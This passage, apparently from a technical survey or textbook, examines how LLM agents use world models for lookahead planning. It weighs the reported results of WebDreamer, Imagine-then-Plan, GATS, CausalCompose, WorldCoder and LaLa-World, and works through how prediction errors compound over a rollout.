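where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, $N(c(s,a))$ is the number of visits to the state that action $a$ leads to, and $w$ sets how much the search favours exploration. Suppose the search has visited a state 10 times, taking action A seven times with $Q = 0.7$ and action B three times with $Q = 0.6$. With $w = 1$, A gets $0.7 + 0.57 = 1.27$ and B gets $0.6 + 0.88 = 1.48$. The search tries B again, although A looks better so far.

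The rewards can come from the language model itself, such as the probability it assigned to the action, how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. In Blocksworld, Hao and colleagues combined the action's probability with the number of goal conditions the predicted state met.

With 20 rounds of search, LLaMA-33B solved all the Blocksworld problems that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. When the same model wrote out a plan step by step without searching, it solved 17%, 2% and none. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 50%, 63% and 40% without search. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of search, because a program supplied the legal moves and the reward counted progress towards the goal.

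The advantage was smaller on school mathematics problems. Search raised accuracy from 29.4% to 48.6%, but sampling ten ordinary answers and taking a majority vote reached 46.8%. Much of the improvement seems to come from using more computation rather than from predicting states.

### WebDreamer and its trained predictor

A live website is much harder to simulate than five blocks, and WebDreamer searches far less, comparing a handful of actions, usually one step ahead. Its world model writes a short description of how the page would change, and GPT-4o scores the result. The scoring prompt includes a warning that predictions may not match the real site and an instruction to treat implausible ones as probable failures.

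GPT-4o is slow and expensive as a predictor, so Gu and colleagues also trained a small one, Dreamer-7B. They had no large collection of recorded web actions, so they made one:

1. Software opened pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and took random actions. About 84% were clicks, and the rest were hovering, typing and choosing from menus. It favoured elements that had just appeared, such as a button inside a newly opened menu.
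2. It took a screenshot before and after each action.
3. Qwen2-VL-72B, a large model that accepts images, compared the screenshots and described the change.
4. After filtering out failed actions, blocked pages and potentially harmful content, the researchers had 3.1 million interactions from 1.2 million addresses.
5. They trained the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B to write the description from the first screenshot and the action alone.

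The large model is given the real result, so its descriptions record what happened, and the small model learns to predict it. Random browsing also covers actions that a competent agent would rarely take. But it probably doesn't often end in a completed purchase or a deleted account, so Dreamer-7B's training data may include few examples of the actions most important to predict.

#### Success rates

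Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on three benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on private copies of websites. The other two use real websites, with 100 tasks for Online-Mind2Web and 104 for Mind2Web-Live in these tests. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | Predictor | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | none | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
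| Tree search | real website | 26.2 | not run | not run |
| WebDreamer | GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer | Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer | Qwen2-VL-72B, untrained | 21.0 | 31.0 | 18.3 |

Training made the 7-billion-parameter predictor more useful on all three benchmarks, and the trained predictor did better than an untrained model ten times its size. Training on a further 25,000 examples from each VisualWebArena site raised its score there from 21.9% to 23.2%. With the untrained small predictor, WebDreamer was no better than the reactive agent on two of the benchmarks. It still gained five points on Online-Mind2Web, so some of the improvement there may come simply from comparing several candidates.

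The 11-point gain on Online-Mind2Web is less certain than it looks. A success rate $p$ measured on 100 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/100}$, which is 4.4 points for 26% and 4.8 points for 37%. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{4.4^2 + 4.8^2} \approx 6.5 \text{ points.}$$

The 95% confidence interval would then be $11 \pm 12.8$ points, or roughly −2 to 24, which includes no improvement. But the agents attempted the same tasks, so the uncertainty depends on how many tasks only one of them solved. If WebDreamer solved 11 extra tasks and lost none, the interval is about 5 to 17 points. If it solved 21 extra tasks and lost 10, the interval barely excludes zero. An automatic judge that agreed with people 85% of the time decided what counted as success, which adds noise.

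The three benchmarks are more convincing together. The percentages correspond to 88 successes out of 437 for the reactive agent and 118 for WebDreamer with GPT-4o, a gain of 6.9 percentage points, give or take 5.6 if the results are treated as independent. Lookahead probably helped GPT-4o, but the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

#### Time, reranking and horizon

On VisualWebArena's shopping site, the reactive agent took 88 seconds per task, WebDreamer took 179, and tree search on the real site took 786. Across the three sites, WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the reactive agent and about a quarter as long as tree search. It took slightly more real actions than the reactive agent, while tree search took more than twice as many.

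Gu and colleagues tested whether lookahead helps because of its predictions or only because the agent considers several actions and picks the best, a process called reranking. They removed the predictions and had the value function score the candidate actions directly. On the shopping tasks, reranking alone did slightly better than the reactive agent but fell well short of full WebDreamer, which suggests that the predictions were useful. This is only one experiment, on a site where WebDreamer led the reactive agent by only seven points. The World-Model-Augmented agent gained nothing from an untrained GPT-4o-mini as its predictor, so prompting may be enough only when the underlying model is strong.

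On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer beat the reactive agent at horizons of 1, 2 and 3 steps, but the gain was largest at 1. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the language model's tendency to imagine actions that would advance the task, even when the predicted page had no button for them. Rollouts that began with a bad action therefore appeared to recover, which made all the candidates look fairly good. Errors in the predicted pages also compound over several steps.

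### Why irreversible actions favour simulation

The tree-search agent can backtrack in VisualWebArena because the researchers control the server and can reset the whole site, which they can't do on a live site such as Amazon. There, an agent that simulates actions can compare "place order", "save for later" and "delete account" and carry out only one.

Simulation is less useful for scrolling, opening a menu or following a link. These actions are easy to undo, so the agent can try one and see the actual result instead of relying on a model's prediction. Lookahead is therefore most useful at the few steps in a task that are hard to undo, although WebDreamer simulates at nearly every step.

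Model predictive control also has a weakness here, because it handles wrong predictions by observing the real result and planning again. This works when the agent has opened the wrong category, but after an unwanted order the new observation comes too late. Simulation is most valuable before actions that can't easily be undone, and for those the first prediction has to be right. The WebDreamer experiments measured completed tasks and time but did not count unwanted purchases or posts, so simulation's advantage over trial and error in avoiding them is plausible but unmeasured.

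### Choosing how far to look

If simulation helps more at some steps than at others, an agent could decide at each step whether to use it. The agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks its own horizon $K_t$, from zero up to a fixed maximum. It imagines a single future of $K_t$ steps, reads it, and then chooses a real action, whereas WebDreamer scores several candidates. If the imagined future ends at a locked door, for example, the agent can look for a key first.

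One version prompts the language model to choose how far ahead to simulate and to reflect on the imagined future, without further training the policy. With Qwen3-8B as the policy, it completed 41.4% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 19.3% for a reactive agent and 28.6% for Reasoning via Planning. The predictor was another Qwen3-8B, trained on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts, so the system as a whole had training on ALFWorld that a plain prompted agent lacked.

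The other version learns when to look ahead. Expert demonstrations show which action to take but not how far the expert looked. Liu and colleagues estimate this by giving the policy imagined futures $\hat\tau_t^{(k)}$ of different lengths and checking which one makes the expert's action $a_t^*$ most probable:

$$\tilde K_t = \arg\max_k \left[\log p(a_t^* \mid s_t, \hat\tau_t^{(k)}) - \lambda k\right].$$

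The penalty $\lambda$ discourages looking further ahead than necessary. The policy first learns to imitate both the action and this horizon. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks and penalizes it for every imagined step.

This agent completed 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 70.7% for an agent that only imitated experts. Without the reinforcement learning stage it completed 71.4%, so adding imagined futures to imitation made almost no difference, possibly because those futures follow the expert's actions during the imitation stage but the policy's own guesses in use. It is also hard to tell how much of the final gain comes from lookahead, because the imitation agent had no reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues reached 77.6% on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B and reinforcement learning alone. *Imagine-then-Plan* reports 85.1% for the same model after training on expert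 demonstrations as well as reinforcement learning.

The evidence is clearer for choosing the horizon step by step. Liu and colleagues' adaptive agent did better than agents with a fixed horizon while using less computation, and it also beat agents that chose horizons at random. With a fixed horizon, success rose and then fell as the horizon grew, while computation kept rising. Success peaked at about three steps, compared with one for WebDreamer. This fits the earlier finding that a fine-tuned model can predict ALFWorld almost perfectly, while real websites remain much harder to predict.

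### Learning facts to plan with

Another way to improve lookahead is to give the simulator facts it lacks. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2025) introduces LWM-Planner, which does this without changing the language model's weights. After each attempt at a task, the model reads a record of the attempt and writes short facts, such as "there is a hole at (3,0)". To test a fact, the system replays the attempt with the fact in the simulator's prompt. It keeps the fact only if predictions of the next step improve, and drops it if later observations contradict it.

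The agent uses these facts to propose actions, predict results and judge states. It then searches a tree, typically with four actions at each state and a depth of three, which allows up to $4 + 16 + 64 = 84$ simulated steps for one real action. Each action's value is

$$Q(o_t, a) = r' - \lambda_{\text{step}} + \gamma \hat V(o'),$$

where $r'$ is the predicted immediate reward, $\lambda_{\text{step}}$ is a small charge for taking a step, $\hat V(o')$ is the estimated value of the predicted next observation, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the fact about the hole lets the simulator predict that a certain move ends the game, and its $Q$ falls.

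Most of the benefit in this game came from the facts. Over 300 steps, a reactive agent scored −265 in total, the same agent with facts scored 20, and the full planner scored 32. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap heavily. In CrafterMini, a small game about making tools, the scores with and without search were almost identical at 150.3 and 149.7. In three ALFWorld environments, by contrast, facts combined with search gave the highest average every time, although facts alone made the reactive agent worse in two of them. Holt and colleagues also found that lookahead without learned facts could reduce performance.

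Facts of this kind deal with the hidden state that language models struggle to track, but the agent has to discover them first. It learns where a hole is by falling in. That is fine in a game it can restart, but much less acceptable if it learns what a button does by deleting a customer's records.

### Comparison with newer models

Most of WebDreamer's results come from GPT-4o, and newer agents score higher on Online-Mind2Web, some by a wide margin, without a reported simulation step. WebDreamer's best score was 37%. Princeton University's *Browser Use* results page lists 40% for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports 72.3% for its 27-billion-parameter agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for a model that has since been superseded. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the tasks and the judge may differ. Replacing the base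 model has raised scores several times as much as adding lookahead did.

Lookahead could still improve a newer model. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 360 desktop tasks. In the baseline, a language model proposed three actions, and the same model, with a different prompt, chose between them without predictions. With Qwen3-VL-32B and a limit of 15 steps, the baseline completed 43.8% of the tasks. Adding WebDreamer's predictions lowered this to 41.4% at a horizon of 1 and 40.1% at a horizon of 2. With a limit of 50 steps, the predictions made almost no difference.

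The researchers then replaced the predictor's output with real screenshots. For each candidate action, they saved the state of a virtual computer, carried out the action, took a screenshot and restored the saved state. Seeing real screenshots two steps ahead raised success modestly, from 43.8% to 48.0%. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 57.4% of tasks without a judge or lookahead. When the agents also received written tutorials for each task, even real future screenshots did not significantly improve success.

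In *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They trained a model on examples of correct actions to score candidate actions directly, and it chose better than lookahead with a world model. A version trained on the same examples but also given predicted screens did no better. Gu and colleagues found the opposite when they compared simulation with reranking. The difference may be due to the judge. GPT-4o was only prompted, and describing the outcome may have helped it consider consequences that a trained scorer already takes into account. If so, the trained scorer has an implicit world model that makes the explicit one redundant, at least for ordinary tasks.

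Nguyen and colleagues used another language model to sort 2,116 failed attempts by cause, all from agents that were given the real future. Most often, the agent wrongly judged the task finished and stopped. The next most common cause was that the judge could not tell which future was closer to the goal, and it often repeated an action that had already failed. In these cases, $\mathrm{sim}$ was essentially perfect and $\mathrm{score}$ was the weak part, so a more accurate world model would not have helped. All the models came from one family and none of the judges had been trained to compare futures, so lookahead may offer larger gains than these agents achieved.

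## Attaching a separately trained dynamics model

Most of the agents described so far use a language model as the predictor, so every simulated step requires a model call. Engineers can avoid much of this computation by attaching a different predictor. It can be a small neural network, a graph of transitions, a computer program, or a latent model, which predicts a compressed code for the next image instead of the image itself. Such a predictor can learn how one particular environment behaves, whereas a prompted language model has to rely on general knowledge. However, most of these predictors work in only one environment.

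### A small network that checks the language model

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes Hybrid World-Model Planning, a method that attaches a small network to a language model. The tasks involve workflows, chains of tool calls, resource allocation and repairs. The state is a graph of nodes such as subtasks or tool calls, with links showing how they depend on each other. Each node has a status, such as pending, completed or failed, and the agent succeeds when every goal node is complete.

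The network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, so it is at least 70,000 times smaller than Dreamer-7B. Song and Cai trained it on transitions generated by the environments' true rules. Given a graph and an action, it predicts each node's next status and the action's validity, value and risk (the probability that the action fails).

At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The network predicts the outcome, validity, value and risk of every available action.
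2. Software adds a short list to the language model's prompt, containing the actions with the highest predicted value and those with the highest predicted risk.
3. The language model picks an action and writes down which nodes it expects to change.
4. Software compares these changes with the ones the network predicted.
5. If the overlap is high, the agent keeps its action. Moderate overlap raises the action's estimated risk. If the overlap is low, the language model receives a description of the disagreement and must revise its prediction or its action, or justify them.
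6. If the action's risk is above a threshold, the language model sees safer alternatives and chooses again.
7. The agent carries out the action and observes the real result.

Let $L_t$ be the set of nodes whose status the language model expects to change, and $N_t$ the set that the network expects to change. The overlap is their Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

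$$C_t = \frac{|L_t \cap N_t|}{|L_t \cup N_t|}.$$

If neither predicts any change, $C_t = 1$.

Suppose node 7 depends on nodes 3 and 4, both still pending. The language model selects node 3 to execute and predicts that nodes 3 and 7 will be completed. The network predicts that only node 3 will change. Then $L_t = \{3, 7\}$, $N_t = \{3\}$ and $C_t = 1/2$. In Song and Cai's sample prompt, this disagreement triggers a revision, with a message that node 7 is still waiting for node 4. Once the language model drops node 7 from its prediction, the overlap $C_t$ rises to 1.

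The formula compares which nodes change but not what they change to. If the language model predicts that node 3 will be completed and the network predicts that it will fail, both sets are $\{3\}$ and the overlap is a perfect 1. Only the separate risk check could detect that disagreement.

#### Simulated and live results

In the main comparison, the method completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for a language agent that replans as it goes and 76.6% for the next-best hybrid, excluding a variant of the same method. Its lead over the replanning agent was larger on long tasks, at 75.8% to 47.1%. The best planner that used the network without a language agent completed 62.5%, but used about 260 tokens per success, compared with about 15,000 for the hybrid.

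In these large-scale tests, Song and Cai simulated the language model with a program that draws actions, mistaken predictions and the results of corrections at random. They set its error rates from five GPT-4o-mini episodes on one benchmark, then multiplied those rates by 0.90 for the other three. The method's success depends on how often a language model fixes its mistake after a warning, but that rate is largely an assumption here. Repeating the simulation with eight random seeds does not reduce this uncertainty. The 17-point gain is best read as an estimate of what the method would achieve if the assumed rates were right.

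This may also explain why the network's accuracy had little effect on task completion. The hybrid whose network predicted 69.8% of transitions correctly completed 77.7% of tasks, while the one whose network predicted 99.5% correctly completed 76.9%.

When Song and Cai ran GPT-4o-mini itself on the four benchmarks, it completed every task with or without the network, so the success rate could not improve. Adding the network reduced the share of wrongly predicted node statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% and increased token use by about 20%. The paper also reports live success rates on one of these benchmarks of 75.5% without the network and 79.5% with it, so the perfect scores may come from an easier set of episodes.

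In another live test, the agent followed links through a database of facts. Its success rate rose from 83.3% to 87.2%, and the share of wrong predictions fell from 88.8% to 79.7%. The agent completed most tasks even though most of its written predictions were wrong. Correcting such predictions is useful only if the agent relies on them to choose its actions.

Song and Cai also prove a result about single steps. If the language model makes an error with probability $p$, the overlap check detects a fraction $\alpha$ of errors, and the language model repairs a fraction $\beta$ of those detected, the remaining error rate is

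$$p(1-\alpha\beta).$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.75$, 40% of the errors remain. The proof assumes that a correction never turns a right prediction into a wrong one. This assumption is doubtful in practice because the network also makes mistakes, and the language model is prompted not to contradict the network without an explicit reason.

### Searching a graph of transitions

GATS, which Williams and Nowicki (2026), in *GATS*, introduced in July 2026, moves the language model almost entirely out of planning. It describes a state as a set of facts and predicts the effect of an action with three layers, which it tries in order:

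1. **Written rules.** Each rule lists the facts an action requires, the facts it adds and the facts it deletes. These predictions have a confidence of 1.
2. **Counts from execution logs.** This layer predicts the action's most frequent past effect. Its confidence is $\min(n/10, 1)$, where $n$ is the number of times the logs contain the action.
3. **A language model.** For an unknown action, GATS asks a language model, assigns the answer a confidence of 0.5 and stores it for reuse.

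The predictions form a graph with states as nodes and actions as links. If two sequences of actions lead to the same state, they share a node, so the planner doesn't have to explore what follows twice. The search balances promising and untried actions in much the same way as Reasoning via Planning. It values an action at

$$v = p\,V(s') - \lambda(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the confidence of the prediction, $\lambda$ penalises uncertainty, and $V(s') = 10/(d+1)$ for a predicted state $d$ steps from the goal. A state two steps from the goal has $V = 3.3$. If the prediction came from the language model and $\lambda = 1$, the action's value falls to about 1.2.

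On 100 artificial tasks with dead ends and limited resources, GATS succeeded every time without calling a language model during planning. Language Agent Tree Search, which uses a language model to propose and evaluate actions, succeeded on 92% with 37 calls per task. A reactive agent succeeded on 64%.

However, the tasks came with a complete set of correct rules, and GATS used these for every prediction, so the headline result shows that search works well with a correct model, not that GATS learned one. The rival agents used Llama 3.2, a language model from 2024, to guess the effects of actions. When Williams and Nowicki removed the rules, GATS still succeeded on 100% of tasks using the log counts, but the logs came from the same kinds of task. They acknowledge that their search becomes impractical beyond about 20 actions and ten steps, and many web pages have more than 20 links.

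The counting rule would be risky in a real shop. Suppose the logs contain ten clicks on "place order", and eight succeeded while two failed because the address was missing. GATS would predict success with full confidence, even for an order with no address, because its confidence depends on how often the action appears, not on whether the results agreed or what state the shop was in.

### Why recorded behaviour can mislead an agent

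Even a model that accounts for the visible state can mispredict the effects of actions if the people in its training data acted on information missing from that state. For example, a shop might have 100 orders, 50 of them for items in stock. Only those 50 ship the same day, and marking an order "priority" has no effect. But the clerks can see the stock level, which is missing from the model's input, and they mark 45 of the in-stock orders as priority and only 5 of the others.

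In the shop's records, 45 of the 50 priority orders shipped the same day. A model fitted to these records correctly predicts that a priority order has a 90% chance of shipping that day. An agent then uses the model to plan and marks every order as priority, and only 50% ship. In the notation of causal inference,

$$P(\text{ships} \mid \text{priority}) = 0.9, \qquad P(\text{ships} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{priority})) = 0.5.$$

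The first probability describes orders that clerks chose to mark, but a planner needs the second, which describes what happens when an agent marks orders regardless of stock.

A second paper, Song and Cai's *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2027, the year of the conference it is for), studies this problem in agents that coordinate several tools, such as payment and shipping services. Song and Cai prove that more recordings of the same kind cannot remove the error. In the shop, this error adds $(0.9 - 0.5)^2 = 0.16$ to the expected squared error of the best possible model fitted to the records, however many orders they contain.

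They also tested this in an artificial system where they could vary the influence of a hidden factor. As that influence rose from zero to its maximum, the squared error of a model fitted to passive data grew from 0.043 to 16.309, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The problem was smaller when the visible information was more closely related to the hidden factor. A shop could therefore reduce the problem by including stock levels in the agent's observations.

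The proposed remedy, CausalCompose, searches logs for actions in one tool that are repeatedly followed by changes in another, in the same direction and after a similar delay. It combines these links into a causal graph. When the language model proposes an action, software checks its prerequisites, predicts its effects through the graph and prompts the model to revise it if something is missing or inconsistent.

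This does not fully solve the problem, because CausalCompose treats logged actions as experiments. The clerks' records could pass its test, since shipments regularly follow priority marks after a steady delay. Marking orders at random would reveal the effect of the marks, but random actions are risky when they can't be undone.

Song and Cai compared CausalCompose with a sequence model, which predicts from recorded behaviour without causal structure. They tested both on ALFWorld's household tasks and on τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve retail or airline customers.

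| Agent | Retail | Airline | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 38.1% | 18.2% | 41.8% |
| Sequence model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.3% |
| True causal graph | 52.4% | 23.8% | 42.5% |
| CausalCompose | 54.9% | 39.1% | 49.6% |

The agent did worse with the sequence model than with no world model in retail and ALFWorld, as expected from the theory, but better in the airline tasks. Many of the retail percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that the test had only about 21 tasks. If so, the scores of 33.3% and 38.1% differ by one task.

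CausalCompose beat an agent that had the true causal graph, so it is also unclear how much of its advantage comes from causal knowledge. In another test, Song and Cai raised the success of an agent with the true graph from 45% to 75% just by highlighting its current goal, which suggests that presentation may matter as much as the predictions. There are strong theoretical reasons to distinguish observation from intervention, but these agent results are only weak evidence that hidden causes explain the sequence model's failures.

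### World models written as programs

A language model can also write the predictor as code. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), GPT-4 writes a Python program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. A separate planning algorithm then uses the program to choose actions. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with WebDreamer, where the language model itself makes each prediction.

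The agent starts with a few random actions and records what happens. GPT-4 writes a program to explain a sample of these records, and software tests the program on all of them. If the program predicts any transition wrongly, GPT-4 receives the failed cases and debugs the code. The process repeats when later actions produce results the program fails to predict.

The program must also be optimistic, meaning it must contain some route from the starting state to a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never found the key. GPT-4 might write a program in which touching the key earns a reward. The agent then goes to the key, learns that touching it earns no reward, and corrects the program, but by then it is closer to opening the door.

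Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how long this can take. If any state is at most $D$ actions from any other and the agent needs at most $K$ surprises to correct its program, it reaches the goal within $D(K+1)$ actions. With $D = 20$ and $K = 9$, that is 200 actions. The proof assumes a deterministic world, a perfect planner, a set of possible programs that includes the right one, and an agent that can recover from its mistakes.

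In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned a usable program from its first 50 actions. Conventional deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. A reactive GPT-4 agent had the same general knowledge of the game but solved only 15% of basic levels. Writing the program took about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15 at the time, and the agent could then keep playing without calling the language model again. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, so it was not relying only on prior knowledge of the standard rules.

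Sokoban suits this method because its rules are fixed and the agent sees the whole state as a list of objects. *PatchWorld* (Bai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to text environments with hidden state. Its programs keep a record of what is probably true, such as the contents of a drawer, and correct it after each observation. A language model writes and repairs the program using recorded sessions. Software accepts a repair only if it improves predictions on a separate set of sessions, because many programs can fit the same records, including ones that merely memorise them and fail on new sessions.

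Agents that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded 76.4% of the time on average across seven environments, matching or exceeding agents that used a language model for lookahead. Bai and colleagues also gave the programs a memory for exact wording. This made the predicted text more accurate but the agents' decisions worse, which supports the earlier argument that text accuracy is a poor measure of a world model.

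### A latent model that reads actions in words

Programs are much harder to write when the observation is a camera image. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) handles this case with a latent model that accepts actions in ordinary language. A vision network, kept fixed during training, compresses each image into a code $e_t$. A predictor takes recent codes and a phrase such as "move 2 left and 4 up", and outputs the code $\hat e_{t+1}$ for the next image. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and actual codes.

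LaLa-World is separate from a language-model agent, but its predictor is an adapted language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Describing actions in words also makes it easier to combine datasets, since the number 4 might mean a distance in one robot dataset and a force in another. Translating both into phrases let the researchers train one predictor on seven simulation and robot datasets, along with captioned videos and pairs of edited images that have no numerical actions.

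To plan, the system receives an image of the goal. A search algorithm samples sequences of actions, software puts them into words, and the predictor estimates where each would lead after $H$ steps. The algorithm prefers sequences with a low cost

$$\lVert \hat e_{t+H} - e_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

and samples new ones similar to the best. The cost compares only the end of the rollout with the goal image, so it cannot express an instruction such as "don't knock anything over on the way". A language model could propose the actions or add such conditions, but in these planning tests the search algorithm did all the choosing.

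LaLa-World achieved an average success rate of 72.1% on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier latent method, which used a separate model for each domain. On a second group of tasks, including real-robot data, the averages were 50.5% and 44.8%, a difference that could be noise. Training on images and videos as well as control data made the model less sensitive to wording. When Song and colleagues rephrased the actions, the average score fell by 6.8 points for a version trained only on control data and by 0.6 points for the full version.

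The researchers also compared LaLa-World with a model of similar size that learns to generate images, using the same data and vision network. LaLa-World planned 13.9 times faster than the generative model at its better setting and scored 59.4% to the generative model's 48.0%. Planning apparently doesn't require a detailed picture of the future. A person checking the plan does need one, so the researchers had to train a separate decoder to turn LaLa-World's codes into images. These images can contain errors that are not in the codes.

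### Comparing the predictors

These experiments used different tasks, so their success rates can't be used to rank the designs. The designs differ more clearly in what each predictor requires and in what people can check.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Breadth | Cost of a prediction | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (Song and Cai) | 70% to 99.5% of transitions, with the state fully visible | One type of task graph | Very low | By testing only |
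| Transition graph (Williams and Nowicki) | Exact if the rules are right, weaker from counts | Actions with rules or logs | Very low, unless it needs a language model | Each rule and link is readable |
| Program (Tang and colleagues) | Can fit every recorded transition | Environments with compact rules | Very low after writing the code | The code is readable |
| Latent model (Song and colleagues) | Good enough to guide planning, but errors are hard to interpret | Several visual domains | Moderate | Needs a decoder |
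| Language model | Near perfect in some games after fine-tuning, much lower on websites | Very broad | High | Text is readable, the reasons for it may not be |

The predictors that are easiest to inspect require someone to first reduce the environment to objects, facts or rules. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap (2026)*, a survey, points out that a predictor written as a program gives exactly reproducible predictions and allows formal verification, which would be useful for checking an agent's plans before it acts. But verification only checks the program against its stated rules, so it can't show that the environment still follows them.

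Separate predictors can accurately predict a workflow or a puzzle for very little money. But human behaviour is hard to reduce to a short program or a table of past effects, and none of these experiments tested whether a predictor could anticipate people trying to stop the agent. This limits how far such predictors change the argument about danger.

An engineer could combine the types, using written rules for payments and a language model for anything unfamiliar. Williams and Nowicki project, but did not measure, that in open-ended settings rules would handle about 60% of predictions, counts from logs 30% and a language model the remaining 10%. Even if the projection is right, the language model would predict the results of new actions, for which there is the least evidence to check its predictions against.

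## Prediction errors and the limits of lookahead

Lookahead can fail in three ways: the world model can predict the wrong outcome, the planner can choose an action because the model overrates it, or the agent can misuse a correct prediction. A more accurate world model reduces the first two problems, but it doesn't help an agent that ignores or misreads correct predictions.

### How errors build up over a rollout

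If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all $H$ steps of a rollout right is $p^H$. With $p = 0.95$, that is about 60% for 10 steps and 36% for 20.

Real errors aren't independent, and this can make the result better or worse than the formula suggests. For example, errors can cluster in a few difficult tasks. If a model is always right on 90% of tasks and right on half the steps in the rest, its average per-step accuracy is 95%, and it gets about 90% of ten-step rollouts completely right.

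Errors can also cause more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that language models make more mistakes on a long task when their context includes their earlier mistakes. Prompting a model to check itself did not fully fix this. Limiting the context to the most recent turns helped a lot, but only because the task didn't depend on anything older. This method wouldn't work for a simulator that has to keep track of a file deleted 30 turns ago.

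Other errors make no difference to the agent. The WebShop simulator built by Li and colleagues is 79% accurate per step, so it should get only about 9% of ten-step sessions entirely right. Yet when actions chosen in the simulator were carried out in the real shop, they succeeded about two-thirds as often as the agents normally did there. One reason they succeeded this often is that a wrong product description counts as an error even when the actions still work.

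For quantities such as a robot's position, it matters whether the environment magnifies small errors. If each step adds a new error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, the error after $H$ steps is at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an approximate version of this bound. With $L = 1.2$, the bound is about $26\epsilon$ after 10 steps and $187\epsilon$ after 20. With $L = 0.8$, it never exceeds $5\epsilon$. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a test of world models in simple physical scenes, found that error grew exponentially in one model and much less in three others. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest.

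#### Predicting several steps in one pass

The build-up of prediction errors depends partly on how developers design the simulator. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on ScienceWorld. With the usual step-by-step rollout, the score for correct facts fell from 94 out of 100 at one step to 74 at ten.

The proposed design first summarises the history as a list of facts. A language model then reads the full sequence of planned actions and predicts in one pass what each action changes. A program applies these changes to the list, so no predicted state goes back into the model as input. The design's score fell only from 96 to 89. A step-by-step simulator that also used a summary fell from 93 to 85, so much of the improvement seems to come from the summary and its training.

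The researchers also added a false fact, an extra cost of $5,000 a week, to the summary for a simulated company. This lowered the step-by-step simulator's score by 8 to 14 points, depending on the horizon, and the one-pass simulator's by 1.7 on average. The drops were already 8 and 3 points, respectively, after a single step, before either simulator could feed anything back, so compounding explains only part of the difference.

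Another test gave each simulator the same company history with different business strategies. Two simpler simulators that averaged more than 80 points on ordinary predictions did not reliably match their forecasts to the strategy they were given. Such a simulator would be little help in choosing between strategies. The one-pass design passed this test, but Wang and colleagues have not shown that it helps an agent plan. It also needs the full list of actions in advance, whereas WebDreamer chooses each imagined action after seeing the previous predicted page.

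### What a real observation corrects

Replanning after every real action limits this build-up, so the agent's prediction before its tenth action can be as reliable as the one before its first. The factor $p^H$ then applies only within a single rollout, which helps explain why WebDreamer did best at a horizon of one step. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) recommends cautious horizons and a regular return to observed evidence.

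But an observation corrects only errors about what it shows. If the agent has lost track of something the page doesn't show, the error stays in its record and affects later decisions. Song and Cai (2026) studied this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, with agents that received an observation after every action. In their paper, "world model" means the agent's own written record of the current state, not a predictor of future states.

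At each step, a language model read the record and chose an action, then a second call updated the record from the new observation. The tasks were a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, a maze of locked doors, and a chain of tool calls. Song and Cai varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on. Attempts ran for up to 40 steps, with 100 attempts per setting in the main test.

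In the puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5 and never with a size of 20 or more. A finer scan showed that success dropped at a size of about 14. In 71% to 78% of the failed attempts that Song and Cai analysed, the record became unreliable before the agent took its first invalid action, typically two steps before. A monitor might be able to use that warning, but they detected the problem by comparing the record with the true state, which a deployed agent doesn't have.

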